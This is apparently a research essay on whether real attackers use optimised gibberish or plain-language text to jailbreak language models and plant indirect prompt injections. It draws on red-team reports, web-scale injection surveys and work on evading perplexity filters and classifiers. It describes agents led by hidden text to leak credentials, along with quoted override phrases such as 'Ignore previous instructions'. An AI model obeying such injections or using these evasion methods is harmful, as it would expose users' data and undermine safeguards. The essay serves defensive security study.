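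## The view that attackers have little use for gibberish

Some security researchers doubt that gibberish matters much even where it would get past every reader and filter. Attackers have limited time and money, so they tend to use the easiest method that works. With language models, that method has usually been to write to the model in plain language.

### The cheapest way to defeat a stop sign

Researchers who study altered images often justify their work with the example of a stop sign that an attacker has changed just enough for a self-driving car to misread it. Gilmer and colleagues compared this attack with knocking the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Altering the sign subtly takes effort and expertise, and the attack may still fail on the software in a real car, in different light or from another angle. Wind also blows signs over, so the car's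 designers have to prepare for a missing sign whether or not they expect attackers.

If an attacker crudely knocks down a sign, people will notice and put it back up. With text, though, the easier attack is often less conspicuous, since a plainly worded sentence takes almost no effort to write and looks less odd than a string of nonsense.

### Evidence from phishing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made this argument about machine-learning security in general. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would most move a model's output towards a chosen result. Searches for nonsense strings commonly use gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights.

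To see what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" produced six. This is weak evidence, because a journalist describing an incident may not use researchers' vocabulary.

Their main evidence came from a security company whose software looks at images of web pages to detect phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software gave an uncertain score to 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping once they had found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the software. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping images (20). Six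 pages had neither a logo nor a name.

Apruzzese and colleagues say they can't be certain how the criminals made these pages, since a blurred logo could come from guesswork or from a calculation. Their sample included only pages for which the software gave a low-confidence result, whereas a very good optimised attack would produce a wrong result with high confidence. The study shows that simple tricks are common, but it could easily have missed a few optimised attacks.

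They also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winning team of two sent only 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see what their rivals did. A one-person team needed 608 queries and 12 days. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, apparently by automating the work, and probably put in little human effort.

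Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. The contest also suggests that automated trial and error can be the easier option when the target allows thousands of attempts, but many real targets don't. Facebook's first layer of defence against spam, for example, blocks rapid automated activity, and a spammer usually can't tell which layer stopped a post.

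### From phishing pages to language models

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, applied the argument to language models. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide. The model is also only one part of a product. In one operation, the team used handwritten injections to discover a product's internal functions, had the model write a script that ran them, and extracted private user data.

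Bullwinkel and colleagues add that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than nonsense suffixes do, despite all the research on the suffixes. They give no figures, but this is useful evidence because anyone can find a forum post without a detector. A person alone with a chatbot also has no reason to avoid looking strange, so if nonsense were the easiest way to jailbreak a model, it should have shown up on forums.

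Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a clever input. *PromptFix*, by Rebholz, reports that in an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic's red team stole an employee's cloud credentials by emailing them a ready-made prompt and asking them to paste it into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes a similar trend among outside attackers. Early injections could be as simple as a direct command to AI agents in a Wikipedia article. As models became better at resisting these, attackers added elements of social engineering, the kind of manipulation con artists use on people. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real injections increasingly resemble social engineering.

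OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with a short list of tasks. It then says that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system, which is really the attacker's. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, but the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might concern a new employee process, so the request suited the attack unusually well. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses.

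OpenAI compares two kinds of readable text, persuasion and blunt commands. Its account shows that readable attacks can work on a modern agent, but not that gibberish would have done worse.

### The wording of attacks found in 2026

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the threat report *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The report classified the wording of injected text that Unit 42's systems had detected on web pages.

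| Wording | Share |
|---|---|
| Social engineering, such as a claim of authority | 85.2% |
| Code-like syntax meant to break out of the surrounding data | 7.0% |
| The same command in several languages | 2.1% |
| One command split across several parts of the page | 1.8% |
| Garbled text | 1.8% |

"Garbled text" here means an instruction partly disguised with odd punctuation and broken phrasing, not an optimised string. Unit 42 also uses "social engineering" loosely, applying it to a hidden line that tells an AI to ignore its instructions and print the word "cabbage" five million times, which involves little persuasion. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that attackers use ordinary language than for OpenAI's claim that attackers have become more subtle.

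In April, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Most of the injections came from individual site owners who seemed to be playing pranks or experimenting. Others tried to make AI assistants recommend a business, or told AI agents to stay away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and these were simple. Attackers had not even adopted at scale the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. If they aren't widely copying ready-made attacks, they probably aren't putting much effort into finding new nonsense strings. However, detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

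More serious criminals have also used plain instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing email, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that targeted both a person and their AI assistant. The person received a password-protected attachment, while hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Attackers often hide such instructions in web-page comments, invisible text, Base64 encoding or zero-width characters, according to Barracuda, but the instructions are still readable once revealed or decoded.

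### What the searches could have missed

Google first searched for well-known phrases, such as "if you are an AI", then used a model and human reviewers to check the results. It acknowledges that this might miss uncommon wording. The security company Forcepoint published similar findings the same week, and its systems also responded to patterns such as "Ignore previous instructions", according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. A search like this won't find a nonsense string unless a familiar phrase appears on the same page. It could also miss OpenAI's polite email, so the gap affects estimates of skilful readable attacks too.

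Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Zorz also reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

Other papers can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is by repeating earlier claims. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns software that watches networks for intruders, says there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. But it takes this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no independent evidence.

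Even if real attackers never compute gradients, they might still use gibberish. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes automatically and keep the ones that work best. This is usually less efficient than following a gradient, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

### When nonsense would be worth the cost

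The argument from cost depends on prices and success rates, and both can change. Suppose that finding a nonsense string costs *C* more than writing a readable attack, and that each success is worth *V*. Let *p* be the success rate of the nonsense, *q* that of the readable attack, and *N* the number of times the attacker can use the string before someone blocks it. The nonsense is the better investment if

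*N* × (*p* − *q*) × *V* > *C*.

As an invented example, suppose that finding a nonsense string costs $2,000 and each successful attack earns $100. If nonsense works 60% of the time and plain language 50%, the attacker must use the string more than 200 times before the extra income exceeds the cost of the search. If a new defence cuts the success rate of plain language to 1% and leaves nonsense at 60%, 34 uses are enough. A defence that stops only plain language can therefore make nonsense more attractive without making it cheaper or more effective.

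A success rate of 1% is plausible. Anthropic reported that figure in November 2025 for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in browser-based work, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But the same training may also stop gibberish, in which case *p* falls too and the attacker gains little by switching to it.

A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" is more likely to push attackers toward gibberish, because a nonsense string contains no such phrase. Barracuda recommends detecting this kind of language as one of several measures. However, attackers have easier ways around such a filter. On one page advertising a scam product, Unit 42 found 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement, including encoded, split and translated versions of the command. OpenAI likewise describes attackers turning to persuasion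 when blunt commands stopped working. In the reported cases, then, attackers adapted to defences by disguising or rewording plain language. They would have more reason to try nonsense if defenders blocked those methods too.

Some defences give attackers no reason to switch to gibberish. OpenAI checks whether ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party. If so, it either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This check applies to what the agent does, however the attacker worded the injection.

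Searching for gibberish strings may also become easier. An attacker may not have to search at all, since a string that somebody else found on an open model sometimes transfers to a commercial one. The person behind the scam advertisement pasted two dozen injections into one page, and adding a ready-made nonsense string would have taken almost no extra effort. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection, and these tools could include such strings.

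Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos. He thought attacks were expensive because it was hard to build a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common feature, not because of the optimisation. AI agents are now good at that kind of engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If any had, the agents rewrote it until none did. Anthropic concludes that AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders".

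That case involved malware, not the wording of injections, but a similar loop could generate new nonsense strings as defenders block the old ones. This would reduce one disadvantage of nonsense, that defenders can block a fixed string by exact match, whereas attackers can easily reword a sentence. But AI can also write and test thousands of persuasive emails, so automation makes nonsense more attractive only if it saves more effort on nonsense than on good prose, or if the prose has stopped working.

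### How a shift would show up

An optimised string should be easier to recognise than an optimised logo, because people are unlikely to guess a jumble of characters that works. An investigator who finds a suspicious string could rerun the attack with and without it. If the string raises the success rate and small changes to it remove that increase, someone probably optimised it. Corrupted text or a stray piece of code would not have this effect.

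To learn how common these strings are, defenders would need to search without relying on familiar phrases. They could give a test agent a random sample of pages and emails and record any action that its user had not requested. Repeating this every few months with the same method would show whether the strings were becoming more common or researchers were getting better at finding them. Identical strings on unrelated sites, or a growing trade in suffixes on the forums where handwritten jailbreaks now dominate, would suggest that attackers were sharing or selling the strings.

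If attackers switched from plain language to gibberish soon after a defence blocked their plain-language attacks, and attackers facing systems without that defence did not switch, the defence would be the likely cause.

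## Direct jailbreaking: whether automatic filters force attackers to write readable text

A user trying to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't normally have to get the message past another person. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore saw little value in making such attacks inconspicuous (*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, 2023). Gibberish could still be a bad choice if an automatic filter blocks it, if the provider reviews the account afterwards, or if the chatbot's answer is too poor to use.

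These pressures apply mainly when someone else runs the model. As Jain and colleagues point out, a person who has a model's weights can train its refusals away and doesn't need a jailbreak. But when an organisation installs an open model for its staff or customers, those users can't change it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) notes that such installations lack the moderation and abuse detection that surround commercial models, so the organisation has to add its own filter.

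### How a perplexity filter scores a message

The defence aimed most directly at gibberish is the perplexity filter, which blocks text that is too improbable. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a simple one from counts of neighbouring tokens, known as bigrams. They counted the pairs in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. The probability that token *b* follows token *a* is then

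*P*(*b* | *a*) = (number of times *b* follows *a*) / (number of times *a* appears).

They also added one to the count of every pair. Without this step, a pair missing from the collection would have a probability of zero, and a single such pair would make the perplexity infinite.

The filter moves along the message in overlapping windows of eight tokens, each of which contains seven neighbouring pairs. It multiplies the reciprocals of the seven probabilities and takes the seventh root:

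perplexity = (1/*P*₁ × 1/*P*₂ × … × 1/*P*₇)^(1/7).

Perplexity is a kind of average. If every token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the one before it, the perplexity would be 100.

If six pairs have a probability of 1/100 and the seventh has one of 1/1,000,000, perhaps because an ordinary sentence contains a rare surname, the reciprocals multiply to 100⁶ × 1,000,000 = 10¹⁸. The perplexity is the seventh root of that, about 373. In a window of nonsense where all seven pairs have a probability of 1/100,000, the perplexity is 100,000.

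Boreiko and colleagues set their perplexity threshold at 38,276, so the filter easily passes the sentence with the surname and blocks the nonsense. The filter allows an isolated odd pair but blocks a window with many of them. If the remaining pairs stay at 1/100, four one-in-a-million pairs give a perplexity of about 19,300, which is still below the threshold, and a fifth raises it to about 72,000, which is above it.

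They chose this threshold to pass 99.9% of natural text, and it passed about the same share of ordinary prompts from a separate collection. But a filter that counts pairs can pass a meaningless string if its pairs are common, so an attacker could aim for such strings. Other perplexity filters use a language model's probabilities, which depend on all the preceding text.

### What the first filters caught

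Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested the idea soon after Andy Zou and colleagues published their search for nonsense suffixes, which researchers call GCG. They used it to make 1,407 attack prompts and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. (This figure isn't comparable with the threshold of 38,276, because a different model produced it from whole prompts.)

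Alon and Kamfonas also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts, some of which had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or foreign words. They removed most of these false alarms by training a classifier on the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. This worked because an attack prompt contains a full request and a long suffix, while many of the high-perplexity harmless prompts were very short. In the final test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

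Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on five open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, and the filters stopped practically every GCG suffix. They then tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence, by making the search favour low perplexity as well as a harmful answer. The search struggled to achieve both. At the setting where its strings nearly always passed a simple filter, only about 20% passed a stricter one that scored ten tokens at a time, and the strings were hardly more effective than no suffix. Shortening the strings from twenty tokens to ten raised average success from 32% to 52%, and 32% of the shorter strings passed the stricter filter.

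Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT paraphrase each message before it reached the model. This cut the attack success rate against the model Vicuna 7B from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests without a suffix. Paraphrasing destroys a fragile string but preserves the meaning of a readable jailbreak. When Pratap and colleagues tested a defence based on several rewrites of each message, readable jailbreaks succeeded slightly more often with the defence (16.0%) than without it (13.3%).

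The early evidence therefore suggested that filters would push attackers towards readable text. But Jain and colleagues warned that the filters might have looked strong only because the search methods of the time were weak.

### False alarms and rare attacks

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly blocks. This rate averaged 6% for the simple filter and 9% for the stricter one in tests by Jain and colleagues, who considered blocking about one harmless request in ten "untenable" for a real service.

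The harm from false alarms also depends on how rare attacks are. Let *r* be the share of messages that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks that the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The proportion of blocked messages that really are attacks is

*r* × *t* / (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, 100 of them contain a nonsense attack, and the filter catches all 100.

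| False positive rate | Harmless messages blocked each day | Share of blocked messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |

Even at the lowest rate, ten out of eleven blocked messages are harmless. Attacks made up just under 1% of the prompts that Alon and Kamfonas collected, nearly a hundred times their share in this example. A filter that seems precise on such a collection could be much less precise on real traffic.

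The false alarms would also fall mainly on users who write in certain languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests into other languages and ran them through their filter, which was built from mostly English text. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 29% of the German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean translations. Adding counts from more languages should reduce this problem, but a worldwide service could hardly use the filter as it is.

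A provider therefore has good reasons to set a loose threshold, or to respond to improbable messages with something milder than blocking them all. Jain and colleagues suggested passing them to other defences or using them to help identify malicious users. Both are sensible, but they give gibberish attacks a better chance of succeeding than the early detection rates imply.

### What happened when attackers adapted

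Boreiko and colleagues ran five published attacks on ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests. They ran each attack first without a filter, then again after changing it to produce only text that would pass their bigram filter. The table shows average success rates.

| Attack | What it adds or changes | Original, no filter | Adapted, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
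| Random search | A hand-written template and an optimised string | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | An optimised string | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | A readable passage, altered automatically | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | The request itself, which another model rewrites | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | A suffix designed to be fairly fluent | 10% | 10% |

Without the changes, the filter reduced the success rates of both random search and GCG to nearly zero, which is broadly consistent with the 2023 studies. With the changes, the same attacks lost only a few percentage points and still had the two highest average success rates. Attackers had to choose more common pairs of tokens to pass the filter, but they did not have to write text that reads as if a person wrote it.

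The success of random search is weaker evidence for gibberish than it looks, because its prompt combines the optimised string with a fixed template that a person wrote in ordinary language. The experiment didn't test the template alone, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 82% and 13% to the string. GCG is a cleaner comparison because it adds only the string. Its lead over the readable attacks is much smaller and inconsistent. Excluding random search, adapted GCG did best on six of the ten models, AutoDAN on three and BEAST on one. Unlike the others, GCG also needs the model's weights.

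Boreiko and colleagues tested whether the adapted strings succeeded only because counting pairs is a weak way to filter. They adapted random search to filters that use a language model's own probabilities. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with either the bigram filter or the model-based one. The bigram filter raised the typical amount of computing needed by about half, and the model-based filter raised it about sevenfold. They argue that the extra computing gives a false sense of security. That seems right for an attacker with decent hardware, since a single data-centre graphics processor could do even the larger amount in under an hour.

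With a stricter filter that let only 95% of natural text through, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. In the earlier example, a filter that strict would block about 50,000 harmless messages a day. A perplexity filter might therefore force attackers to write readable text, but few providers would accept blocking so many harmless messages.

The models in the main test were small and are now old. Boreiko and colleagues also tried the adapted prompts on larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and success rates stayed high on most of them regardless of the threshold. The hand-written template may again account for much of this success.

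### Filters that judge the content

Perplexity filters are no longer the main obstacle on well-defended systems. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) say in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the main safeguard in production is now a trained classifier that examines the user's message and the model's answer for harmful content. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage version. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activity. The second is a stronger classifier that examines both sides of any suspicious exchange.

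Readable attacks have less of an advantage against content classifiers than against perplexity filters. In *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), three readable attacks on a small open model succeeded 57%, 76% and 45% of the time, with or without a perplexity filter. Llama Guard, a content classifier from Meta, reduced these rates to 32%, 33% and 10% when it checked the prompts, and to 24%, 23% and 10% when it checked the answers. Pratap and colleagues also found that a perplexity detector flagged none of 100 readable jailbreaks at any of five thresholds. But four of the six models they tested refused all of these jailbreaks without any filter, so getting past the detector often gained the attacker nothing.

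*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared readable attacks with an attack that combines a template and an optimised string. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4 Turbo. The last three columns give the share of prompts that each filter flagged before the model answered. The bottom row gives these shares for undisguised harmful requests.

| Input | Attack success with no filter | OpenAI's moderation tool | Llama Guard | o3, an OpenAI reasoning model |
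|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template and optimised string | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request and sets it in a scenario) | 90% | 34% | 92% | 97% |
| TAP (another model refines the request) | 66% | 61% | 69% | 97% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 56% | 57% | 62% | 93% |
| Harmful request alone | – | 77% | 96% | 99% |

Adding the template and string made harmful requests easier to detect. This attack leaves the request in plain words, so the filter can still respond to its subject. The rewriting attacks change those words, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged them less often than the undisguised requests. An attacker facing a content filter therefore benefits from hiding the subject of the request. Readable text is often a good way to hide it, but fluency alone doesn't help.

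These filters also flag harmless prompts. Llama Guard flagged 6% of them and o3 flagged 14%. Another filter, PromptGuard, caught nearly every attack but flagged every harmless prompt. Xin and colleagues chose harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as the history of bomb technology, so the rates for everyday messages should be lower. The attackers in this study had not adapted to the filters, and the work on perplexity shows how much adapting can matter.

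In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated search for text that makes a classifier treat a harmful question as harmless. The search adapts its attempts based only on whether earlier ones were blocked, yet it succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and the one that checks messages to GPT-5. People had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and found only one fully successful attack.

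UK AISI has not released the strings it found on the two companies' systems, but it describes no fluency requirement in its search, so they are probably gibberish or close to it. If so, this is the best evidence that gibberish still matters for direct jailbreaking, because the strings succeeded where months of human effort had mostly failed. However, they only got past the classifier. To stop the model itself from refusing, the researchers used a basic human-found jailbreak, which they describe as much easier to develop. Boreiko and colleagues' strongest attack also combined an optimised string with human work.

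Zhu and colleagues later tested this attack and 27 other jailbreaks on Anthropic's deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. UK AISI's attack got through 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A readable jailbreak that posed as a government biosecurity drill got through 84% of the time on two of the three models, and some elaborate ciphers got through between 52% and 92% of the time. The rest, including a set of ready-made GCG suffixes, almost never passed. Success depended on designing the attack with this classifier in mind, and neither gibberish nor readable text was reliably better.

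Few subjects are as well defended as biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that expert testers needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful content. An attacker who can succeed in ten minutes has little reason to search for an optimised string.

### Whether the answer is any use

A jailbreak that gets past a filter achieves little if it makes the model answer incorrectly. To measure this effect, Zhu and colleagues asked Claude models harmless biology questions with and without each of their 28 jailbreaks. On average, the small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible.

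GCG suffixes barely reduced performance on any of the models. UK AISI's attack reduced it by less than 5% on the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers. A likely reason is that the added string leaves the question intact, so the model can ignore the string and answer normally. Ciphers reduced performance far more on weaker models, which had to decode the question first. The number of tokens a jailbreak added predicted the performance loss, but the improbability of its text did not.

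Some readable attacks do much worse by this measure. Zhu and colleagues cite Nikolić and colleagues, who found losses of more than 90% for PAIR and TAP on older models. Both attacks have another model rewrite the request, which can change its meaning. An attacker who wants a precise technical answer may therefore do better by adding nonsense to the original question than by rewording it fluently.

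This advantage applies only once the model has agreed to answer, since the harmless questions gave it no reason to refuse. It may also be smaller for longer tasks. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent, nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, and UK AISI's attack hurt performance much more than it had on single questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the text that accompanied the string rather than the string itself, and expect that an attacker could improve that text.

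### Later review of accounts

A provider can reduce the problem of false alarms by counting how often an account triggers a filter and acting on the pattern rather than on single messages. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has less than a one in ten million chance of triggering five or more alarms, provided that the alarms are independent. They won't be independent for some users. A person who always writes in Finnish could trigger Boreiko and colleagues' filter with most messages and look like a persistent attacker. The provider would have to check what caused the alarms before it banned anyone, so it would also matter how a human reviewer judges a strange message.

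Account review especially hinders attackers who have to search on the live system. UK AISI's search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The searches cost only roughly $330 and $210, but the institute used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and it says repeated alarms would probably get an ordinary account banned. At 1,000 messages a day, a single account would need almost two years to send 660,000 queries. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, which is why UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across large amounts of traffic.

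*Diagnose Before You Refine* limited its readable attacks to ten queries per request. Its target was much weaker than a commercial system, so the results don't show that ten queries would be enough against one. They do suggest that readable text, where it works at all, can leave far less evidence on an account. An attacker can also avoid leaving evidence by transferring a string from an open model, but the ready-made suffixes that Zhu and colleagues tested rarely got past the deployed classifier.

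The search is less of an obstacle if attackers can reuse its result. UK AISI's strings worked on harmful questions that were not used in the search, so one person could run the search and share a string with others. Those people would send far fewer suspicious messages, and reviewing their accounts one by one might reveal little. UK AISI withheld its strings, code and some details of the method to reduce the risk of such sharing, and says that both companies have developed specific countermeasures.

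## Indirect prompt injection: whether anyone sees the planted text

An attacker using indirect prompt injection doesn't need an account that a provider could monitor. Several people and programs may come across the planted text before the agent acts on it, but they don't all see the same thing.

### From a web page to an agent's context

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a reliable kettle, and an attacker has put instructions for the agent on a shop's product page. The shop's server sends the page as code, along with technical information called headers. A browser turns the code into the page that visitors see, but doesn't display the headers, the programmers' comments or the metadata, which describes the page to search engines and other software.

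The agent may receive the page's code, a plain-text extract or some other version of the page. It may also rely on a search service that picks a few passages from a large collection. The text it receives goes into the model's context with the user's request. The context is the material the model uses to decide what to do.

| Who could notice | What they can see | Why they might miss the text |
|---|---|---|
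| The site's owner | The code, and anything outsiders submit | The owner may not check, or may have planted the text |
| Visitors | The displayed page | Browsers may not display that part |
| An automatic scanner | Whatever version the service gives it | It may look only for familiar phrases |
| The agent's user | The answer, and perhaps a request to approve an action | The agent may not show what it read |

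Some services don't scan the page at all. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) points out that a defence checking only the user's message will miss the planted text.

An attacker who runs the site can put text where browsers won't display it, so it doesn't have to look natural to visitors. An advertiser may be able to do the same in the code of an ad that runs on many sites. Someone who can only post a comment or a product listing has fewer options, because the site normally displays what they submit and the owner can delete it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* describes product reviews and support tickets that contain instructions human reviewers can't see. That works only if the site accepts hidden formatting or invisible characters. If it accepts only visible text, gibberish in a product review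 has to get past the shop's moderators and customers.

### Who plants text, and where

Site owners planted most of the text that researchers have found. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the web archive that Google also used. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. In the table below, a host is roughly a website.

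| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| A contributor, such as someone advertising a job | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| A commenter or other user | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Khodayari and colleagues found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 on 11,722 pages. Many of these were not attacks on an agent's user. The most common wording told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Thousands of other injections were meant to detect AI programs or stop them from reusing a site's content, and only 13 were meant to steal data.

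The researchers then checked whether visitors could see the text.

| Where the text was | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the response that browsers don't display | 10,779 | 70% |
| The displayed part, but concealed | 2,703 | 18% |
| The displayed part, and visible | 236 | 2% |
| No longer there in January 2026 | 1,583 | 10% |
| On a page that would not load | 86 | 1% |

Even in the displayed part of the page, 92% of the injections that the researchers could still check were hidden. The text was usually in a low-contrast colour or tiny letters, covered by an object, or positioned outside the visible area.

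These figures overstate how easily an outsider can hide text, because about half of the injections were in headers, which a commenter normally can't change. The survey also doesn't report visibility separately for owners, contributors and commenters.

Hiding text from visitors can also hide it from the model. For example, text in a response header never reaches an agent that receives only a plain-text extract of the page. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, and gave each model four versions of every page. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's code, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's full response.

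The researchers' explanation is that plain text loses the signs that someone had hidden the instruction. That is plausible, but the rates for the two longest versions are low partly because many of these pages were too long for the models, which produced no usable summary in 20% of runs with the code and 26% with the full response.

Closed commercial models flagged the injection in 25% of runs, and small open models did so in 5%. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

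### What the survey would have missed

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 key phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variations on it. They checked the 31,206 matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, so the 15,387 confirmed cases are fairly reliable. But this search, like Google's, would have missed a nonsense string with no familiar phrase near it.

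The search method also affects what the survey can show about wording. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task and that 54 templates covered 95% of them. But they searched largely for commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they were bound to find mostly such commands. They describe their count as a lower bound and acknowledge that they may have missed disguised, non-English and previously unseen wording.

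They considered using perplexity to find suspicious text, but it needed too much computation to run on more than a billion pages. Checking only the text that pages don't display would take less, but that text is full of code, product numbers and tracking labels, so a perplexity filter would probably raise a lot of false alarms.

Even so, the survey shows that people already plant text for machines where visitors won't see it. An attacker with a working nonsense string could put it in the same places.

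### Nonsense in the accessibility tree

Johnson, Pham and Le (2025), in *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, tested optimised strings on an agent that browses the web. The agent reads each page as an accessibility tree rather than an image. This tree is a structured text version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers, and it lists the page's text, links and buttons. The software numbers each item so the model can respond with an action such as clicking item 142.

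The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and pages from five real websites. For each page, they chose an action and used GCG, the search method from jailbreaking research, to find a string that would make the model take that action. The chosen actions included refusing to help the user cheat on a chess site, clicking an advertisement on a brewery-tour site, and closing the tab on Google Translate.

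An attacker can't know what a user will ask an agent to do, so a string that works with only one request is of little use. Johnson and colleagues therefore optimised each string on 25 requests and tested it on 200 others. The agent took the attacker's action at least 83% of the time on every site. The attack failed more often when the user's request pointed to one obvious action, such as clicking the site's logo.

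They also tried to find a single string that would make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider on many different login pages. After optimising the string on eight pages, they tested it on eleven others. The agent leaked both the username and the password on three of these, and at least one of the two on six. In their scenario, a malicious browser extension adds the string to every login page. An attacker who had already installed such an extension in the victim's browser could probably steal the details more directly.

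The researchers say the attacker can keep the string out of sight by putting it in a web address, making the letters transparent or using the page's styling to hide the element that contains it. The string can also be long, since visitors won't see it. But the hiding method has to suit the agent, because browsers normally leave an element out of the accessibility tree if the page's code tells them not to render it. Text hidden that way might never reach this agent.

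The results depend heavily on what the attacker knows. The strings did not transfer to two other small models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The attacker also has to know how the agent writes its actions, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could change this format regularly. In the tests on the five sites, only the user's request varied. On a live site, an edit to the page could change the advertisement's number and make the agent click on something else.

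The study shows that an attacker who knows the model, the page and the action format can use gibberish to control an agent across many unseen requests. It didn't test a hidden instruction in plain English, so the gibberish may not have been necessary.

### Nonsense around a readable command

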